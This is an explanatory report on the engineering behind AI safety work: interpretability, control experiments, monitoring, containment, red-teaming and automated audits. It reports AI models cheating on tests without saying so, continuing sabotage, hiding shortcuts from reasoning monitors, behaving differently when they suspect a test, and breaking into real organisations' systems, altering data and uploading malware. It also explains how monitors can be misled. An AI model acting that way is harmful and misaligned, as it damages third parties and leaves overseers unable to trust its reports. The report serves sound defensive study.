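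Cross-layer transcoders take a lot of computing because they need a set of decoder weights for every pair of layers they connect. A 20-layer model has 210 such pairs, counting each layer with itself, and a 40-layer model has 820. McDougall and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, kept the computing roughly proportional to the number of layers by using sparse kernels, which are low-level GPU routines that skip multiplications by zero. They also split the decoder weights across many devices.

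To save training time, the researchers started their multi-layer models from finished single-layer ones. Joining these together produced duplicates, because features in different layers represented much the same concept, so they compared the direction each early feature writes with the directions later features read and left out the closest matches. Even so, they released cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. Their ordinary sparse autoencoders cover every layer of all five model sizes, up to 27 billion parameters.

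Google DeepMind (2025) reported storing about 110 PB of data and training more than a trillion parameters for *Gemma Scope 2*. The stored data was 1,100 times the size of the dataset that Anthropic struggled to shuffle. For the previous collection, Google DeepMind (2024) reported saving about 20 pebibytes (22.5 PB) of activations, so storage grew about fivefold in a year and a half.

Other researchers can download the results and skip the training, but they still have to prepare their data in the same way. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that Gemma Scope 2 excludes the special tokens that mark a text's start, end and padding. Qwen Scope, a similar collection for another family of models, filters out unusually large activations but doesn't specify the threshold. Anyone comparing the two could mistake a difference in filtering for a difference between the models.

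Very large open models are difficult even to run. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1 TB at one byte per parameter, so it needs 13 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, before storing any activations. One answer is a shared service such as NDIF, which hosts large open models so that researchers elsewhere can read and change their activations. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) announced collaborations between Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, and several partners, including NDIF.

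### The return to individual neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most single neurons are readable after all. If so, much of this machinery is unnecessary. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the example first used to argue for superposition, and now thinks researchers misread it.

Cammarata's main estimate, based on preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, is that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The figures are not directly comparable, since the newer one depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. For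 example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which Cammarata sees as one job that grew. Cammarata calls the essay's argument a working hypothesis.

A readable neuron might still have no effect on the answer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this with sentences such as "The parents are" and "The parent is". They ranked the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated influence on the choice of verb, kept the top ones and set all the others to their average values. They then calculated

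faithfulness = (s_circuit − s_none) / (s_full − s_none)

where s is the model's preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one. The three versions are the model with only the chosen neurons intact, the model with every neuron averaged out, and the full model. A value of 1 means that the chosen neurons are enough to preserve the preference. About 200 neurons came close to 1, and this circuit was about as small as those built from sparse autoencoder features.

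The earlier case against using neurons to describe circuits depended partly on where researchers took their measurements. Previous comparisons used a layer's output, which already mixes the neurons' contributions together. When Arora and colleagues measured the neurons before this mixing, the circuits were about 100 times smaller.

They also repeated one of Anthropic's circuit-tracing examples, a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The software found 257 influential neurons. The researchers picked 23 with especially clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations in five of the groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. When they suppressed the Texas group, for instance, the model named the capital of another state.

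*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which Anthropic published on November 23, 2026, looked at both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel, and it adds "John" to the output in both cases (the tool is John the Ripper). In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. However, making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so a readable neuron is rarely the whole explanation.

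Researchers also disagree about how many neurons matter at once. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's companion paper, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised sections of one model. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

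That is a serious obstacle to explaining everything a large model computes, but less of one to explaining a particular behaviour, where a few hundred neurons may be enough, as in the verb test. But the verb test covers a very simple behaviour, and the results may not carry over to companies' unreleased models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) regrets that outsiders cannot check whether they do, but expects at least some of the work to transfer.

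### How much engineering neurons would save

Neurons are already part of the model, so researchers who study them don't have to store and shuffle activations or train a dictionary of features. This would save the most work for a company studying its own new models, since it would otherwise have to train features for each one. A university group working on Gemma 3 would save much less, because Google DeepMind has already trained features for it.

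Engineers would still need the browsing pipeline. The figures from inneratom-ai imply that the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons. Saving every neuron's activation on 100 million tokens would take about 270 TB, so an engineer would have to write software that keeps only the useful examples. The order of the text would no longer matter, because a program can keep a running list of the strongest examples whatever order it reads the text in.

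Some new work would also appear, because somebody has to run the AI agents that do interpretability experiments and check their results. Tigges and colleagues had agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, 100 times as much text as Anthropic's pipeline searched. The circuit-tracing software of Arora and colleagues also has an engineering problem. It runs its calculations one after another, which leaves much of the hardware's capacity idle.

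In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons are usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text, but about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, predicts in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that researchers will use different methods for different parts of a model, with neurons covering only some of them. A team that works this way will have to maintain several pipelines.

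Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team has given lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, even as it released its largest collection of them. An engineer who learned only to train these networks would have a narrow speciality, while the techniques for shuffling and regrouping data are useful for almost any large dataset.

### The skills this work requires

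| Skill | Example from this work | If neurons replace trained features |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed data processing | Shuffling activations, regrouping files | No shuffling, but the search for examples remains |
| GPU performance | Sparse kernels, splitting a model across devices | Less training, but large models are still hard to run |
| Linear algebra | Comparing the directions of features | Little change |
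| Visual tools | Example pages, circuit graphs | Little change |
| Causal tests | Overwriting activations and measuring the answer | Little change |

Causal tests need particular care because it is easy to produce a convincing but wrong explanation. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and the standard analysis identified brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that sparse autoencoders and other methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. A team can guard against this by running its whole pipeline on a network with random weights and checking whether it still produces plausible explanations.

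Similar-looking features can also behave differently. A May 2026 article in Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, describes two features that are active on the same word in a question about the colour of grass. The examples that activate them most strongly look alike, and both features raise the probability of words related to green, but their causal effects on the model differ. A researcher would have to change each feature separately to discover this.

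Anthropic's 2024 appeal best matches the top of the table. The company asked for generalists who could build pipelines, run machine-learning experiments and optimise GPU use, and it did not mention linear algebra or causal tests. Its advertisement for an evaluations engineer is closer to the bottom row because it called for experimental design.

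## Building control experiments and monitoring systems

Control engineers build a work environment in which a model could do damage, add safeguards, and measure whether the safeguards work, whereas interpretability engineers mostly work on data that a model has already produced. The deadline experiment measured how often a model conceals failures without being told to, but in a control experiment, researchers test the worst case by instructing the model to attempt a particular harm in some runs. The result is useful even if current models would never attempt that harm unprompted, because a later model might.

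### The parts of a control experiment

Suppose a team wants to test safeguards for a coding agent that maintains a company's payroll software. The team builds a replica with working code, a database of imaginary employees and a queue of tickets, such as a request to add overtime to a monthly report. The safeguards should prevent anyone outside an approved list from gaining access to the salary file.

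If the replica looks artificial, the model may behave differently than it would at a real company. *Empirical Investigations Into AI Monitoring and Red Teaming*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), suggests one way to get real tasks. People do their usual work with a coding tool, and researchers sometimes replace its model with one that tries to sabotage the result. Somebody then has to make sure that the sabotaged code never reaches a product. Citing Buck Shlegeris of the nonprofit Redwood Research, UK AISI considers building such environments difficult enough to be a research problem in itself.

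The tickets need automatic scoring because a safeguard that blocks every action is perfectly safe and also useless. UK AISI wants tasks that the strongest models do fairly well and weaker models do much worse. Otherwise a company could give the work to a weaker model that it trusts, and it would not need the safeguards. The team can therefore report how much of the strong model's advantage survives:

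advantage kept = (u_guarded − u_weak) / (u_strong − u_weak)

Here u is the share of tickets completed. If the strong model completes 80% alone and 74% under the safeguards, while the weak one completes 30%, the safeguards preserve 88% of the strong model's advantage. With completion rates of 80% and 30%, the team would need about a dozen tickets per model to tell the two models apart reliably. If the weak model completed 75%, they would need about 1,090.

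The safety failure needs a definition that a program can check, such as "an account outside the approved list had permission to read the salary file" rather than "the model behaved suspiciously". The program should check this throughout the run, since a permission that lasted one minute still counts. Some ordinary tickets should involve changing permissions. If none did, a monitor could flag every permission change and would perform much better in the experiment than at a real company.

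The transcripts have to include not only the conversation but also every command and its full output, every file change, every attempted network connection, and the monitor's score at each step. Many logging tools cut off long outputs to save space. If the evidence was in the discarded part, the monitor seems to have missed something it never received.

The replica must also be unable to affect anything real. Its passwords don't work on any real system, its network has no outside connection, and an engineer checks both before the first run. Mistakes at this stage have let models into other organisations' systems during tests.

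With these parts in place, the team collects ordinary runs and runs in which the model attempts the harm. The monitor gives each run a suspicion score, and any run that scores above a threshold raises an alarm. The team might set the threshold so that it flags 1% of ordinary runs, then count how many harmful runs it catches. But with 200 ordinary runs, 1% is two runs, and the true false alarm rate could plausibly be from about 0.1% to 3.6%. The team should also measure the catch rate on tickets that it did not use to design the monitor. UK AISI thinks that many of its research areas need a team of 3 to 10 people, which seems reasonable given how much there is to build.

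### From an experiment to a running service

Monitoring real traffic requires most of the same parts as a control experiment, but the company isn't told which sessions are harmful, and the work is continuous. Anthropic advertises for software engineers to monitor models and build oversight mechanisms on its Safeguards team, which is production work rather than research. Monitoring records are also useful to researchers. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists three methods, which are fixed tests, adversarial audits, and monitoring during training and deployment.

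| Step | What the engineer builds | Main skill | A typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting transcripts | Software that records each session whole and in order | Data engineering | The longest sessions go missing |
| Scoring | A service that rates sessions, partly while they run | Low-latency services | A check that times out counts as a pass |
| Setting a threshold | A rule for which scores raise an alarm | Statistics | A threshold chosen for an old model stays in use for a new one |
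| Human review | A page that shows the evidence and hides personal data | Privacy engineering | The hidden part was the evidence |
| Response | Alerts, a duty rota and a way to stop a session | Incident response | An alert reaches nobody at night |
| Audit | Samples of unflagged sessions and planted tests | Statistics, security | Auditors look only at what the monitor flagged |

The text is easy to store, since a million sessions a day at 100 KB each take up 100 GB. But the 50-layer model in the interpretability example produces 400 KB of activations per token, so a million sessions of 10,000 tokens would produce 4 PB a day. A monitor that uses activations therefore has to read them as the model generates text and keep only a score.

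OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates. When a classifier flags something, the system passes the session to automated investigators that use progressively more computing power. They examine the model's tool use, any available reasoning, and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before a person responds: the classifiers, a model that reviews the session, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation.

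Monitoring is layered because careful checks are slow and expensive. If an agent takes 30 steps in 20 minutes, a two-second check before each step adds one minute, but a 20-second check adds ten. The most thorough checks therefore have to run in the background or cover only a few sessions. Even with layers, OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Layering also means that a harmful session missed by the first layer never reaches the better ones. If two layers each catch 95% of the harmful sessions they receive, the system catches about 90%.

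A fault in this software can do more harm than a weak classifier. Suppose the scoring service times out on 2% of sessions and lets them pass. If harmful sessions time out at the same rate as others, the catch rate falls only from 90% to 88%. If half of the harmful sessions are so long that they time out, it falls to 45%, and the dashboard still shows that 98% of sessions received a score.

### Ten harmful sessions in a million

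Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 sessions a day and 10 of them are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

true alarms = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

share of alarms that are true = 9 / 10,009 ≈ 0.09%

Only about one alarm in 1,100 is real, although the monitor classifies 99% of sessions correctly. Doctors face the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease. If each alarm takes five minutes to review, the day's alarms take 834 hours, which requires about 120 reviewers working seven hours each.

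Reducing false alarms helps much more here than raising the catch rate. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% adds one true alarm a day, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% removes 9,000 false alarms a day. For half of all alarms to be true, the monitor could wrongly flag only about nine in every million harmless sessions.

The usual remedy is a second check. If it keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, reviewers get about 8 true alarms and 100 false ones, which take nine hours to review. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is probably wrong, because a harmless session that looks odd to the first check, such as a security engineer testing the company's own network, will often look odd to the second. If the second check instead keeps 10% of the false alarms, reviewers get 1,000 of them and the review takes 84 hours.

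The team can also change the threshold. The next table shows one monitor at three thresholds, with invented rates and a cost of $5 per review.

| Threshold | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged | Alarms a day | Cost of each additional harmful session caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 of 10 | 0.05% | 506 | $420 |
| Middle | 9 of 10 | 1% | 10,009 | $15,800 |
| Low | 9.8 of 10 on average | 5% | 50,009 | $250,000 |

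At the middle setting, the average cost is about $5,600 per harmful session caught, but the last few cost much more. Paying $250,000 would be absurd to catch a rude message but cheap to catch an attempt to steal a model's weights, so a company should probably set separate thresholds for different kinds of harm. A statistician can calculate the costs in this table, but someone else has to decide how much preventing a harm is worth.

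### Zero false alarms

A team might test a new monitor on 3,000 harmless sessions and see no false alarms. The true rate is still unlikely to be exactly zero. If it is p, and the sessions are independent, the chance of seeing no false alarms is (1 − p)^3000. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3000 = 0.1%

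Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials without an event, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. In the service above, a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 false alarms a day. To show that the rate is below nine in a million, the team would need about 333,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms. This assumes that the test sessions resemble real traffic. If they all came from 20 customers, the effective sample would be much smaller, as it was with the 20 coding tasks.

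Harmful sessions are rarer than harmless ones, so a monitor's catch rate is harder to measure than its false-alarm rate. A monitor that catches all 30 simulated attacks in a test could still have a true miss rate of nearly one in ten. Control experiments and past incidents can supply more examples of harmful behaviour. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which a model had previously taken misaligned actions, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of those actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. The test is sensible, but it favours the monitor because a company can only replay incidents that somebody noticed the first time.

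### Review, response and audit

Reviewers may need to read private documents and conversations. Engineers can limit access, log who opens what and delete old records, but hiding personal data from reviewers is harder. If software blanks out every password, a reviewer can't see that an agent copied one from a protected file into a public message. Replacing each password with a consistent label, such as "password 3", hides the secret but still lets the reviewer see that it was copied. UK AISI wants research on tools that redact or paraphrase sensitive material for human auditors. It also notes that people struggle to stay attentive when nearly everything they see is fine. Airport luggage screeners have the same problem, so their software occasionally inserts images of weapons into the X-ray pictures.

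In August 2026, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flagged a concern. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system paged the safety, security and research teams. If they couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false, they were expected to pause the activity. Engineers therefore didn't have to prove that something was wrong before stopping a training run. But frequent false alarms would make this rule very disruptive, so the amount of disruption depends on the false alarm rate of the earlier monitoring steps.

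After the pause, engineers need to reconstruct what happened from the logs, possibly months later, so that the company can explain it to outsiders. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers tracking, investigating and disclosing such cases, and was published with six reports on unexpected or worrying behaviour from the preceding six months.

Auditors look for what the monitor missed, but random samples are nearly useless for finding rare harms. In the example, roughly 990,000 sessions a day go unflagged and one of them is harmful, so an auditor who reads 1,000 at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it. It usually makes more sense to read the sessions that scored just below the threshold, and to plant simulated harmful sessions in the traffic and count how many raise an alarm. OpenAI combines audits of its current internal traffic with recorded incidents, simulated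 attacks and red-teaming.

### A penalty in the wrong place

Many monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. UK AISI expects these monitors to do better than those that see only actions, provided the reasoning reflects why the model acts as it does. An ordinary programming error can undermine that condition.

Suppose a team trains a model by reinforcement learning and penalises shortcuts, in which the model gets credit without doing the task properly. The penalty should depend only on what the model did, but a bug in the scoring program also applies it to the model's written reasoning. The model can then avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. Say it takes shortcuts on 30% of tasks both before and after training, but mentions them on 20% of tasks before and only 10% after. The share of tasks with an unmentioned shortcut has then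 doubled, from 10% to 20%.

A team that monitored only the written reasoning would conclude that training had halved the number of shortcuts, when the model still takes as many as before. These figures are invented, but companies do have to plan for the problem. OpenAI's account of its monitors discusses how to watch agents without encouraging them to hide what they are doing.

An engineer could guard against this bug with a short automated test that pairs one finished answer with several different pieces of reasoning and checks that the penalty stays the same. If the penalty changes, the scoring program is reading text it should ignore. A second safeguard is to detect shortcuts from the model's actions, for instance by checking whether it edited the tests it was supposed to pass, and to compare the number of shortcuts detected with the number the model mentions. Neither check requires new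 alignment theory, but someone has to think of them before the training run begins.

### Containment after the September pause

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026 after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on October 1 after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that the company's frontier training now runs without live internet access.

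When engineers cut a model off from the internet, they have to supply local copies of what its tasks need and keep them up to date. A coding task, for example, may need software packages, documentation and a website to test against. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes this as building an offline world, surrounded by several layers of isolation that the company tests with its strongest models.

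Layers help most when they fail independently. If two independent barriers each have a 1% chance of failing, both fail together once in 10,000 cases. But if both rely on the same login service, one fault in that service can open both. By August, OpenAI had begun to remove potentially vulnerable shared services and to reduce standing privileges, permissions that an account holds even when it doesn't need them. It also designed its network controls so that one compromised program would not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network.

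OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the other main piece of infrastructure, a central system that tracks every job in which a research model generates output. When somebody decides to stop or pause a job, Control Room halts the model's output within 35 seconds. If Control Room goes down, output also stops. This is the safer design, but it means everyone who uses research models depends on one system staying up. Even if it worked 99.9% of the time, research models could be idle for almost nine hours a year.

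The 35 seconds begin only after the decision to halt. On the August targets, the alert could take 30 minutes and the teams' review another 30, so the halt would account for about 1% of the total. An agent that takes a step every 40 seconds could take 90 steps in that hour. Skipping human review in the clearest cases would therefore save much more time than making the halt faster. For example, OpenAI stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

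All of this competes with research for engineers' time. OpenAI wrote in August that its stricter security standards required substantial engineering and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Engineers had to examine each type of job separately before it could resume, and many jobs involving the Astra model were still paused. OpenAI prioritised safety and alignment work, but even those experiments had to wait for a secure environment. The company's admission that its own research was delayed is stronger evidence of an engineering bottleneck than a job advertisement. However, it comes from one company after a security incident, and the research was waiting mainly for security and infrastructure work. Jones's 2021 appeal mentioned security only as one of several welcome specialities.

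## Building red-teaming tests

Engineers build monitors and containment for dangers that somebody has already thought of. Red-teamers look for other dangers, but red-teaming covers three different jobs, and the same result means something different in each. Suppose a coding agent copies the salary file out of a replica of a payroll system. If a tester posing as a thief asked for the file, the safeguards against misuse failed. If nobody asked for it, the problem is the model's own conduct. If the tester switched off the safeguards and told the model to get the file, the test went as planned and showed that the model has cybersecurity ability.

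| Job | Set-up | What the developer gets | Suitable background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing misuse safeguards | Safeguards on, a tester seeking forbidden help | Repeatable ways round the safeguards, the effort each took, harmless requests wrongly blocked | Security testing, fraud investigation, knowledge of the dangerous subject |
| Testing the model's conduct | Ordinary-looking work with a chance to misbehave | Rates of bad behaviour, with transcripts | Experimental psychology, software testing |
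| Testing cybersecurity ability | Safeguards off, a sealed network | An estimate of what the model can do when it tries | Penetration testing (authorised break-ins), vulnerability research |

The last column follows from the work rather than from job advertisements.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with stricter and looser safeguards respectively, gives separate results for each job. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak (a way round a model's safety rules) for Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1 did much better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cybersecurity tests. Anthropic also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during earlier tests. A developer might need to repair a filter, restrict who can use the model or change its training, and a single combined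 safety score would not show which.

Testers who keep trying to misuse a model usually get past its safeguards eventually, so the effort they need is more informative than whether they succeed. British government red-teamers took minutes to find a general-purpose jailbreak for one generation of models and several hours for the next.

Ability tests are easy to misread because a model that refuses the task looks incapable and one that cheats looks skilled. Every model that UK AISI tested for cheating tried to cheat, often without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

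### Automated audits

Conduct testers need many different scenarios because they don't know in advance where a model will misbehave. Building a sealed replica for each one would take years. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, avoids most of that work by having a second model improvise the surroundings:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which is a short description of a scenario. For example, the tested model keeps a charity's accounts and comes across signs that the director is stealing.
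2. An auditor model plays the user and the tools. When the tested model asks to open a bank statement, the auditor invents one.
3. A judge model scores the transcript for several kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving the user.
4. A person reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

In the Anthropic pilot, researchers ran 14 models through 111 seed instructions. By Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), the collection had grown to 181. Two auditors each ran every scenario once and three judges scored each transcript, giving 181 × 2 × 3 = 1,086 scores per model. Because six of those scores come from each scenario, the sample size for predicting behaviour in new scenarios is closer to 181 than to 1,086.

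Writing a good seed takes several attempts. Anthropic suggests trying drafts on an older model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehaves more readily. If even that model does nothing wrong, the scenario may contain no real incentive to misbehave. Researchers then read the transcripts and revise the seed to correct anything odd the auditor did.

Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that outsiders will trust the results more. The third version separates the auditor from the tested model, so users can change either one independently. It also works with Bloom, a tool that examines one chosen behaviour in depth. UK AISI has used Petri as a major part of its tests for whether models sabotage AI research. One set of these tests checked whether models would continue a sabotage attempt. Claude Mythos Preview actively did so 7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 3% of the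 time, while Claude Opus 4.7 never did.

### Checking the judge

There is little published evidence on how well the judges work. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic used judge models from three companies, which should reduce the effect of any one model's quirks, but it didn't report how often their scores matched those of human readers. For a later audit, Anthropic wrote that its grader's scores "seemed well calibrated" when people reviewed individual transcripts.

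An agreement rate alone can also mislead. Suppose a person reads 200 transcripts and finds deception in 10. A judge that never flags anything agrees with the person on 190, or 95%. A judge that flags 12 transcripts, 6 of them correctly, also agrees on 190. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if the person and the judge each kept their overall flagging rate but picked transcripts at random. For the judge that never flags anything, p_e is also 95%, so κ is 0. For the other judge, p_e is 89.6% and κ is about 0.52. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement.

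Human labels can be wrong as well. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) skimmed runs that a grader had marked as cheating and at first assumed the marks were grader bugs. On closer inspection, peralice found that the model had misdescribed its own code and the grader was right. Anyone who checks only the model's summary can make the same mistake.

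A model's reasoning can mislead an automated monitor too. Anthropic ran a monitor over a transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while describing them as simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when the transcript included the model's written reasoning, and about 50% when the reasoning was removed. It would therefore make sense to score each transcript with and without the reasoning, and to have a person read the transcripts where the two scores differ most.

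### Why realism is hard to build

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in one test. If a team ran 1,000 such cases and saw no misconduct, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the misconduct rate at 0.3%. But the limit would be about 7% for the cases in which the model didn't consider that it might be in a test, because there would be only about 40 of them. The 7% may be too pessimistic, since the model may not have acted differently when it considered that it might be in a test, but the team can't tell from this test alone.

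Some clues that a scenario is a test are unavoidable. A scenario about misusing authority, for example, has to give the model authority. Anthropic calls such clues task-driven. Others come from sloppy construction, such as an implausible user or tools that return contradictory results. To reduce these in Petri 2.0, Anthropic's researchers rewrote the seeds with specific names and places, cut language implying that nobody was watching, and moved the temptation later in the conversation. They also added a realism classifier, a model that checks each of the auditor's messages and sends implausible ones back to be rewritten.

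The new seeds cut the rate at which Claude models voiced suspicion by a median of 21.7%, the classifier by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so with both, a model that had voiced suspicion in 40% of transcripts would still do so in about 21%. The measure covers only voiced suspicion, and Anthropic had no firm evidence about suspicion that models didn't voice.

The changes also made several models take fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. When researchers read the transcripts, they found that some of these models had probably missed the better-hidden temptation. To avoid mistaking this for better behaviour, an engineer has to record whether the model saw the temptation and leave out the runs in which it didn't.

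Dish, an add-on for Petri 3.0, uses the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the surrounding software from a model's real deployment. This software changes often, so somebody has to keep Dish's copy up to date.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects it is being tested. In one environment with a tempting shortcut, peralice added a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 then took the shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

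In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied six models at OpenAI. All six handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in tests than in comparable real use, whereas the usual worry is that models behave better in tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured shifted its success rate substantially. A false description of what the test measured shifted the rate the other way.

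These results may be compatible, because peralice's added line revealed both that there was a test and what it was about. If so, engineers should worry less about whether a model suspects a test than about what it thinks the test is for. They could vary the test's apparent purpose while keeping the task the same, and compare the results with the model's behavior in real use where they have suitable records. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI has started to directly track the gap between behavior in tests and in real use.

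In Anthropic's audits, a judge with access to interpretability results concluded that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the audit scores for the effect of awareness.

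### When the sealed network was open

Between January and July 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during capture-the-flag exercises, which are cybersecurity tests where the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from another machine. Irregular, an outside company, had built the test environments. The models were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic.

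Anthropic describes four incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, then downloaded and altered the company's user data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public repository of Python packages, and 15 outside systems ran it. An internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded that the company was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. The command to quit didn't work, and after more attempts to give up, the model broke into a third party's machine.

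The engineering fault was the open network connection. None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope, and the stop command failed in the Opus 4.6 case, which made the problem worse. If the network had been properly sealed, the same bad behavior would not have harmed anyone outside it.

To study the models' conduct separately, Anthropic restarted them from points in the original transcripts after changing the evidence they saw. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of unmodified re-runs. Adding a record that showed a long-established business lowered the rate only to 67%. Opus 4.7 already treated the target as real, but it assumed that it had permission. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and a firm prohibition in the prompt reduced it to zero. The percentages are consistent with about 48 re-runs per version, so the true rate under the prohibition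 could still be as high as 6%.

Mythos 5's behavior is harder to excuse because, although it repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, making the internet look more real did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) classed the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

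Anthropic then built a simulated version with an impossible task. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 could easily be due to chance. In every harmful run, the model had described the situation as fake in some way, this time correctly. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying these rates to real use.

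Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. In their experiments at UK AISI, Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Their advice seems right for deciding whether a model has a problem, but it doesn't help a developer estimate how often the problem will occur in ordinary work.

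In the UK AISI cybertesting incident, UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, as was then its normal practice, and no connection was misconfigured. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) counts 19 such actions across Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents.

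### Checks before, during and after a run

Most of the checks for an open connection are ordinary engineering:

1. From inside the test machine, try to reach outside addresses before each batch of runs. Refuse to start if anything answers except the connection to the model.
2. Watch network traffic during the run, and end the run if traffic goes anywhere it shouldn't.
3. Search the network logs afterwards for outside addresses.

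The first check would have caught the fault before any model started work. Reading a random sample of transcripts would probably not have revealed the break-ins, since Anthropic's July review found them in only six of 141,006 runs.

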